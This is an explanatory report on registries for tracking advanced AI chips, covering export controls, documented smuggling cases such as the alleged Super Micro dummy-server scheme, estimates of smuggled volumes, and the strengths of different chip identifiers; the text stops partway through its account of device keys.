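# Tracking Advanced AI Chips with Registries: Identifiers, Evasion and the Cost of Delay

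## What a chip registry is and what it relies on

A chip registry is a maintained record of individual AI chips that lists each chip's owner, the location the owner has declared, and its past transfers. An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. An identifier connects each entry to a physical chip. It may be a serial number on a label, a number burned into the silicon at the factory, or a secret key that the chip uses to sign messages. A registry can be no more reliable than this connection. If a smuggler can move the label from one chip to another, every entry can look correct while the registered chip is in another country.

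AI chips are a small and costly part of the chip market. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguished them from gaming processors such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 by the capacity of the links between chips. These links matter because training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of processors to exchange data for weeks or months. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk put the price of the most common AI chips, Nvidia's A100 and H100, at $10,000 to $40,000 each. Most buyers are data-centre operators, which are well placed to keep track of their chips.

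### Why governments want to know where the chips are

Export control is the reason with the most legal force today. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, under rules administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. The set of controlled chips has changed since then. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing chips for China with link speeds just under the limit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023 and turned to total performance, performance density and whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

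The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, followed in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, in force since 19 November 2026. The new rule rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS's stated reason for adding them is the risk of diversion, which means the movement of a chip to a place, owner or use that the rules forbid. The new rule also covers data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips remotely in third countries.

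To enforce these controls, officials need to know what happens to a chip after it is sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on the ability to check who ends up with a chip and to notice diversion through third countries, but do not provide that ability.

Some governments also regulate the training of AI models directly. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and EU regulators depend on the developers' own figures. With a list of who holds large numbers of chips, regulators would at least know whom to ask. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hardware suits regulation better than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. Large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse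 a buyer, officials can count the units, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production.

Proposed treaties depend on such a list even more heavily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text, would ban large training runs and maintain continuous on-site verification at declared clusters of chips. That verification achieves little if a signatory has a second, undeclared stock. Shavit likewise argued that the more chips there are outside the system, the larger a training run has to be before inspectors can reliably detect it. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), splitting a run across many small sites is less efficient and requires more hardware in total, so a registry that covers a large fraction of the world's chips makes such a run harder to equip.

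### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC fabricates them on silicon wafers in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chips are easiest to count during fabrication. Shavit found that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could produce chips at the necessary level of miniaturisation, and he thought that monitors on their production lines could establish the global total fairly simply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists factory inspections as a way to determine how many chips a plant makes and what kind.

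The wafer then goes to another plant, where workers cut it into separate dies and package them. These plants are more numerous and more scattered than the factories, which is why Shavit wanted secure, verifiable transport between steps. A server manufacturer builds the packaged chip into a server, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data centre. The company that owns the server may only be renting floor space there.

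Sellers and regulators tend to lose track of chips at the commercial end of this chain. Chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user, and Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that CSET's Jacob Feldgoise sees each transaction along the way as an opening for smugglers. Because the chips are made abroad, American law enforcement also has more trouble detecting a diversion or intervening.

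*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a 2023 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that Nvidia can have little contact with buyers after a sale. Someone who had helped place a large order told the researchers that the only later dealings with Nvidia were to replace broken chips. IAPS judged that a small cloud company in South or Southeast Asia could buy thousands of chips without arousing suspicion, keep some running for real customers, and ship the rest to China under false labels. BIS rarely inspected such firms unless there were obvious red flags. Bloomberg's reporting, as the research group Epoch AI summarises it, suggests that one Singaporean cloud provider has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

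Much of the missing information is split among different companies. The distributor knows which reseller took the server, and the reseller knows its own customer, but no rule requires both to report to the same place.

### How the idea of a registry developed

Shavit's 2023 design, which he called a chip-owner directory, was meant for checking compliance with rules on AI training. Inspectors would pick a random sample of an organisation's chips and examine logs of what those chips had computed. To draw a fair sample, they would need a complete list of the chips. Monitors would therefore start at the factory, and each holder of wafers or dies would be responsible for any that went missing before the next holder took over. This unbroken record is called a chain of custody. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would list its unique number next to the owner's name. Owners would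 have to update the entry when they resold or damaged a chip, and a claim to have lost a great many at once could trigger an investigation. The random inspections would also test the directory.

Export-control specialists proposed a similar system for a more immediate purpose. In July 2023 an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk suggested that BIS check the location of a small random sample of the controlled chips sold, since it could not track every one. That October the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the proposal into a programme in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The underlying problem, CNAS wrote, was that BIS had "no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be located". Without a declared location, an official who finds a chip cannot tell whether it has moved. Under the plan, exporters would make the first registry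 entries as a licensing condition, and owners would report every resale, loss or destruction. Inspectors would compare the number on a sampled chip with the registry and look for signs of tampering. CNAS thought a pilot might cost less than $1 million.

In the same year, Asterisk argued for a chip registry to a general readership, citing cars, company shares and nuclear material as precedents. It largely took the identifier for granted, saying that manufacturers already put unique numbers on their chips and that these were "relatively hard to remove".

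In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger. Auditors could use the ledger to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. The researchers treated the identifier as an open question, because nobody had settled how to add one cheaply without harming the chip. They also noted that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a list of who owns computing power, and asked whether small users could be left off it.

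By 2025, registries had become a standard part of treaty proposals. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the entry at each sale. It rates this as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an agreement among allied countries start with unique numbers and a registry covering each chip from fabrication to destruction. Tracking hardware on the chips would come later. Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that entries also include declared uses and that certified third parties audit the facilities.

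The optimism about timing is reasonable for the bookkeeping, which resembles what many industries already do. It is less reasonable for the identifier. Ramiah and colleagues want a "tamper-proof" registry, but a database that nobody can alter does not stop someone from using a heat gun to remove a chip's label and replacing it with another.

### What exists in December 2026

No official registry of individual AI chips appears to be in operation. In April 2026, Ansari classed registries as "near-term", a category for mechanisms that need engineering work but no fundamental research. In June 2025, CNAS was still urging BIS to use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. The Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, is still a bill.

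BIS instead relies on several partial sources. Tavenner's interview lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and overseas end-use checks. Licence files cover only exports that need a licence, which can leave out a lot. The licence requirement was extended to five more countries in November 2026, and several of them are large markets for data centres. The new requirement still exempts sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters, although the exporter has to report those sales.

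The nearest thing to a working registry is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025. It lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells), and the records feed into BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a real start, but it is only about a quarter of the 450,000 or more advanced chips that smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate Tavenner cites. The tool also leaves out competitors' chips, and the new requirement does not cover every kind of customer.

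### Matching the record to the hardware

Suppose a registry lists chip number 4711 at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. An official who wants to rely on that entry has three separate questions to answer:

- Does the entry correspond to one real chip, and does every real chip have an entry?
- Is the object in the rack in Johor chip 4711?
- Is chip 4711 in Johor?

The record-keeper has to deal with gaps in coverage. Sastry and colleagues discuss "ghost chips", which a factory makes without declaring them, but consider them unlikely because advanced factories are so hard to build. Chips sold before a registry opens are a more ordinary and probably larger gap. By 2023, Shavit already counted hundreds of thousands of these, and warned that governments might be unable to find some of them or fit them with better security. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to identify existing stockpiles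 before they become too hard to track.

Even a complete list does not prove that the servers in a rack are the registered ones. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, describes replica servers that were presented at compliance inspections while the real ones were elsewhere. Counting the servers and comparing the total with a list would not have exposed the replicas.

A genuine chip can still be in the wrong country, so its location has to be checked separately. Officials can visit the site or time signals between the chip and servers at known locations. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining such timing checks with a central registry. The checks test the locations recorded in the registry. Without those records, a regulator would have nothing to compare a measured location with and would not notice if a chip never responded.

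None of these questions covers what the chip is doing or for whom. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. Chip 4711 could spend its whole working life in Johor serving a Chinese company over the internet, which is the situation the November 2026 rule addresses.

Someone who wants to move chip 4711 to Shenzhen without being caught can attack the identifier in three basic ways. The simplest is to remove it, so that police who later find the chip in Shenzhen cannot trace it to the buyer in Johor. But the chip is still missing from Johor, so an inspector who asks to see it could still catch the buyer.

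A smuggler can hide a chip's removal by copying its identifier. Suppose chip number 4711 has been smuggled to Shenzhen. The smuggler puts the same number on an older chip, a broken one or a dummy, and leaves that in the rack. Two objects may now have the same number, but this is evidence of fraud only if somebody examines both, and American inspectors can't reach the one in Shenzhen.

The remaining method is to leave the identifier behind. This works when the identifier is on a part that can be separated from the processor, such as a label, a circuit board or a security module. The smuggler ships the processor and keeps that part in Johor, where it continues to pass checks. Searching for duplicates would not reveal the smuggling, because there are none, and a better authenticity test would not help, because the identifier is authentic. A number burned permanently into the silicon, which Shavit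 listed among the priorities for chip designers, defeats this method because it travels with the processor. It protects much less well against copying if another device can report the same number.

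## How AI chips have escaped tracking so far

US prosecutors have accused smugglers of removing the labels and stickers that identify chips, and of putting such labels on fake hardware. Prosecutors in the two main US cases do not claim that anyone forged a number burned into silicon or extracted a secret key. The smugglers had little reason to try, because the paperwork and the outsides of boxes were easier to fake.

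### A dormant company in Texas

In December 2025 the US Attorney in Houston announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, a Texas businessman named Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025.

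Hao Global had been dormant since 2014. According to court documents cited by the news site Click2Houston (2025), it then agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers it received to China.

Much less than $160 million worth of chips reached China. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Hsu paid a North Carolina supplier $53 million, and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth of chips got there. Hsu sent them through Singapore and Malaysia with fake shipping documents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on the plea deal and counts 1,776 H100s, about a quarter of the chips Hsu had agreed to buy.

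The falsified labels come from a related case, which prosecutors have yet to prove. They accuse Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of obtaining Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who buy goods for someone they do not name. These purchasers allegedly said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Gong's workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts, and the new labels would have made that description easier to believe if a customs officer opened a box.

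The US Department of Justice does not mention copied serial numbers or staged audits in the Houston cases. The US government also changed what counted as smuggling in December 2025, the month of the announcement, when it began to allow licensed sales of H200s to China.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

An indictment unsealed in Manhattan in March 2026 concerns far larger quantities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Three men allegedly directed the purchases: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, identified the manufacturer as Super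 Micro, which is not a defendant and says it has cooperated with investigators. No court has ruled on the allegations.

As in the Texas case, the headline figure is for purchases. The shipments that prosecutors specifically say went to China were worth at least $510 million and left between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went to China, because the buyer could not store or use so many.

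The alleged route began when Super Micro received false documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the final user. The servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

Super Micro's compliance team visited the buyer, but prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for such visits by filling the storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the servers. Super Micro's auditors came to one rented warehouse in August 2025. The defendants later set out some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with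 a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Fortune (2026) wrote that the dummies were meant to "fool" the Commerce Department, while prosecutors say only that the defendants tried to pass the inspection.

If the allegations are true, the defendants falsified both the serial numbers and the audits. The stickers identified servers, each of which normally contains several chips, so the defendants did not have to change the chips' own numbers. The dummies did not work, so an auditor who plugged one in and tried to list its processors would have got no response.

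The method was not new either. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, Allen quoted a December 2024 article in The Information, a technology news site, about smugglers who copied serial numbers onto other servers before inspections. Both inspections in the Super Micro case took place after that article appeared.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have too few chips in its Malaysian data centres. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's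 servers.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Outsiders have only a total, which they cannot check. A register would make the dispute easier to settle, although it would not prove either side right. Each of the 136,000 chips would have its own entry, and Nvidia could say which ones it had seen.

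Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a summary of that investigation, quotes Nvidia's position at the time as still "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

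Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public. He replied that his earlier statement "was not a lie", because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) added that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told the senators that this followed inspections at which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". But Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

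McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives reasons to suspect that Megaspeed was a shell for Chinese interests. A new Singaporean entity took ownership of the company three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider when it had no customers and little money. Huang disputed that ownership was the problem and said he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to an unofficial transcript by Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026).

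Senators asked Huang several times how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found his answers evasive. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres, information that a working registry would already contain.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner's figure of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 probably comes from Epoch AI, whose model gives 466,000 for those two years, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity in which a newer B200 chip is worth about 2.5 H100s. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is about 378,000 physical chips.

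Both models build on earlier work by CNAS, which estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

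ChinaTalk added an estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. The 2025 estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked random values for each uncertain quantity 200,000 times and recorded the totals. The same simulation had given 240,000 before news of the Super Micro indictment, so that one case raised the estimate by 30%. The estimated range for the combined total is 193,500 to 1.345 million.

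Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. For the first, its researchers collected indictments and press investigations, which together describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. After adjusting this total for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling, they reached a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

They then multiplied the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each might sell. The inputs are very rough. For 2024, they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

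The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk reused the CNAS result and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market much as CNAS did.

### Why the known cases are only a minimum

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If they know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Epoch AI allows for detection rates across that range and uses 25% as its median, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

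A large share of smuggling is probably still hidden. A successful scheme may never prompt an investigation, and an investigation can run for a long time before it becomes public. In the Super Micro case, BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors announced charges. Journalists also find smugglers mainly by talking to people who sell chips in China, so they are likely to miss a company that arranges its own imports.

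Epoch AI counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in documented diversions, but it does not treat this total as a minimum because not all of the chips are known to have arrived. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing capacity in the total. Prosecutors have not yet proved the first case, and Nvidia says it has accounted for the chips in the second. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the real figure is higher than the documented total, because most smuggling probably goes undetected.

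Officials now depend on tips and chance discoveries to learn of missing chips. Random inspections of registered chips, which CNAS proposed in 2023, would make it easier to estimate how many go missing undetected. The proportion of sampled chips that owners failed to produce would give a rate of loss for the whole register.

### Traces in trade records

Customs statistics offer some evidence of smuggling that does not depend on catching smugglers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

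Smuggling would explain the mismatch well. A smuggler has to hide the servers from Malaysian officials but has less reason to lie when the servers reach China, where selling them is legal. Malaysian customs officers have found such false declarations. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that someone had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure that October, of servers declared as electric components.

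The gap is still indirect evidence. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, when goods pass through a third country, the two customs services may record different origins or destinations. The figures also cover servers in general and do not identify individual chips.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, looked for individual transactions instead. Kondi works for C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, and used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three pathways:

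- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts and came through companies without credentials.
- Traders sent 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
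- Companies with opaque ownership imported chips into Southeast Asia. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The first two amounts are much smaller than the other estimates. Kondi says they almost certainly understate the true volume, because the university records cover only six months and the count includes only chips named in a document. A shipment declared as "computer components" would not be counted. The third amount is much larger, but it is the value of everything Megaspeed imported and does not show how much was diverted.

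### What failed in each case

Most of these schemes relied on more than one deception. The table groups them by the check that failed and includes an assessment of whether a register or a better identifier would have exposed the problem.

| What failed | Examples | Simple register | Stronger identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer was false | Hao Global; Gong's alleged straw purchasers; the buyer in the Super Micro case | Yes, if someone checked the buyer's declared site | No |
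| Nobody recorded a resale | Megaspeed's later suppliers; servers resold inside China | Yes, if sellers had to report transfers or owners had to produce their chips | Only once someone found the chip |
| Someone falsified the identity | SANDKYAN labels; serial-number stickers on dummies | No | Yes, if someone read it from the chip |
| The inspection was staged | The warehouse visits in the Super Micro case | No | Yes, but a weak electronic one would also have worked |

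Better identifiers would not catch a false buyer, because the chips and their numbers are genuine. A register helps by requiring the buyer to declare where the chips will go. Hao Global would have had to name a site for about 7,000 chips, and an official could have asked whether a company with no recent business had such a site.

A similar test would have flagged the Super Micro case. Grunewald reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Officials could have noticed the problem by adding up the register entries for one country, without inspecting a chip. But they would have needed entries for every buyer's purchases and someone responsible for checking the total.

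A simple register would help most with unrecorded resales. If Megaspeed's other suppliers had been obliged to report their sales, BIS would have seen that the company was still receiving chips after Nvidia had cut it off. Sellers inside China, however, will not report to an American register. Grunewald, for example, cites Chinese financing documents that trace one set of banned Nvidia servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller to a drone distributor, and then to the AI company Moonshot, which rents them. Moonshot disputes the documents. A register would not show any of those deals, but it would still record the last owner outside China, who would have to explain where the servers went.

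A register alone is least effective against falsified identities, because a copied serial number makes the false entry look correct. A number inside the chip would have defeated the stickers in the Super Micro case only if the inspectors had read it. The same is true of the SANDKYAN labels, because a number inside the chip doesn't help a customs officer who reads only the outside of the box.

Even an honest inspection can fail to prevent diversion, because a visit at installation confirms where a server is that day, and the owner can move it afterwards. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, containing 2,400 H100s, through a broker in Malaysia. The $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch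 AI nevertheless counts all 2,400 chips as diverted.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Such rentals were generally legal before the November 2026 rule if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They used Nvidia chips in data centres there to build AI models, which they planned to take back to China. No chip had to leave its registered address or change owner, so a register would have stayed accurate.

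Chinese companies may have more computing capacity through remote access to chips abroad than through smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that they have remote access to about one million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggled capacity. The remote-access estimate ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk calls this figure "the mother of all uncertainties". To narrow the range, it calls for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

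## Choosing an identifier, from printed labels to hardware fingerprints

An Nvidia H100 has at least three kinds of identifier: a serial number on a sticker, numbers that software can read, and a secret key inside the chip. It very probably has a fourth, a factory number burned into the silicon. Researchers are also trying to tell chips apart by tiny physical differences. A registry's designers have to decide which of these to rely on, based mainly on what someone would need to fake each one.

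An identifier is weak if someone can remove, swap or copy it without special equipment, or if any device can be programmed to report it. It is forgery-resistant if faking it convincingly on another device takes a lot of money and skill. The stickers in the Super Micro case, which the defendants allegedly moved with a hair dryer, were weak identifiers.

### Printed labels

Every Nvidia GPU has a sticker with a serial number and a bar code. Nvidia (2023) tells customers to look for it on the rear plate of the card. These instructions cover the A100 and H100, as well as the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The chip package often has its own code. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*, packaging plants scribe a two-dimensional bar code on each finished package and link it to another code on the substrate, the small board under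 the silicon. Cameras scan the substrate at every assembly step, so the manufacturer can trace a package back through the machines that handled it.

A printed label proves very little about a chip's identity, because anyone can attach it to something else. Counterfeiters of other kinds of chip also copy packaging and serial numbers, according to *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), the industry association SEMI's summary of a conference talk.

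Labels are still worth recording, because they cost almost nothing and not every smuggler removes them. The server maker Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had gone to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). A manufacturer normally has to match something on the server to its shipping records to determine where it went.

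Some companies sell tags that they say are much harder to copy. DUST Identity suspends microscopic diamond particles in a clear coating, and an optical reader checks their random arrangement. Aerocyonics uses a laser to create patterns of tiny holes, which an X-ray machine can read even inside a package. A worker can apply the diamond coating in the field, so it would suit chips that are already in data centres. A tag identifies only the surface it is on, and a smuggler can leave any other part behind, so an inspector would have to tag the chip package itself. The package is awkward to inspect because the heat sink usually covers it.

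### Serial numbers that software can read

Nvidia supplies a program called nvidia-smi that displays information about the GPUs in a server. Nvidia's manual for it describes three identifying numbers:

- The serial number matches the one on the sticker.
- The UUID (universally unique identifier) does not appear on any label.
- The Per Device Identifier is a 64-bit number that is unique to each GPU.

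Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. Nvidia gives instructions for reading GPU serial numbers through the controllers in Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers. With this method, an operator could list thousands of chips in minutes without opening a rack.

Serial numbers belong to the circuit board, so several GPUs on the same board can share a serial number, and a registry that used it alone might count them as a single chip. The UUID avoids this problem. It also helps with gaming cards, which seem to report no serial number, judging by examples that a user of Nvidia's developer forum collected in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*.

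A serial number reported by software is better evidence than one printed on a sticker because a machine has to be running to report it, which rules out dummies like those in the Super Micro case. But the server's owner controls the software that reports it. Nvidia's manual calls the serial number and UUID "immutable", but this applies to the numbers themselves, and the software can still show an inspector false ones. Faking them takes no laboratory, only some programming skill and the administrator access that the owner already has. Once someone has done it for one server, doing it for a thousand takes little extra work.

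### Numbers fused into the silicon

A fused ID, which the industry calls an electronic chip ID (ECID), is a number that a factory burns permanently into a chip. According to Semiconductor Engineering, test equipment writes it while the die is still part of the wafer. The number usually includes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. No two dies share a position on the same wafer, so each gets a different number. An investigator can use the number to identify a chip's production batch, and can tell that the number is false if it gives a position that does not exist on the wafer.

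Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an inspector can read a fused ID by connecting a standard adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that these GPUs disable the test connection in confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects customers' data. On Nvidia's chips, the inspector may therefore need the owner to turn that mode off first.

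A fused ID is very hard to change. Each fuse is a tiny link that a current can break but not repair. Someone with electrical access could break more fuses and spoil the number, but could not change it to one of their choice. That would require removing the package, rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam (a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale), and repackaging the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the features on advanced AI chips are smaller than most common tools of this kind can resolve. Cankaya adds that a laboratory can check a chip for signs of repackaging. A well-equipped organisation might alter a few chips this way, but a smuggler seems very unlikely to alter thousands.

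A more realistic threat is that a smuggler spoils the number by breaking more fuses. Police in Shenzhen who found such a chip could not look it up directly, but they could narrow the search. Every fuse the factory broke would still be broken, so they could rule out any registered number that required a broken fuse where the chip had an intact one. The more fuses the smuggler had broken, the fewer numbers they could rule out. The spoiled number would still be evidence of tampering.

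### What Nvidia and TSMC are known to use

Cankaya infers that TSMC must have a complete record of the AI chips it has made, with a unique number for each. A technical standard for ECIDs has existed since 2013, factories need such numbers to track faults, and Cankaya would be "surprised" if TSMC had nothing similar. The inference is a good one, since Semiconductor Engineering also describes ECIDs as typical of digital chips. But Cankaya cites no confirmation from TSMC or Nvidia, and a registry should not depend on the inference until the companies confirm it.

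Nvidia's documents confirm which numbers nvidia-smi displays and that the chip's fuses hold a secret key. The manual's entries for the UUID and the Per Device Identifier do not explain how either number relates to a factory record. Regulators would therefore need to ask whether every AI chip has a fused ID, whether an outsider can read it, and whether Nvidia can match the ID to the board it sold.

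A registry must match numbers to boards, because BIS could not identify the buyers of finished products from a list of TSMC's dies. It might also have to link two fused IDs to one product, as with Nvidia's B200, which has two dies in a single package. Cankaya also proposes a way for TSMC to protect its records from later tampering.

### Why a permanent number can still be easy to fake

The IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that Cankaya quotes, compares ECIDs to the serial numbers on banknotes. The comparison works for tracing stolen goods, but it also shows the weakness of ECIDs, since anyone who has held a banknote can copy its number onto another piece of paper.

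A fused ID is hard to alter, but that does not prevent someone from forging it without touching the fuses. Suppose the owner of chip 4711 in Johor reads its fused ID, ships the chip to Shenzhen and programs another device to report the same number. The registry still receives the correct number, and nothing in the reply shows that it came from a different device. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* warns that people can duplicate ECIDs as well as printed codes unless the identifiers are unclonable.

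How hard the number is to fake depends heavily on how an inspector reads it. If the owner's server sends it over the internet, faking it is as easy as faking a serial number. If the inspector opens the server and connects a reader to the test pins, the owner needs hardware that looks like the right GPU and gives the right answer on those pins. That takes more work and may deter many smugglers, but the owner still does not have to discover any secret.

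A device key removes this weakness. It is a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages but never reveals. The registry holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. An identity check then has three steps:

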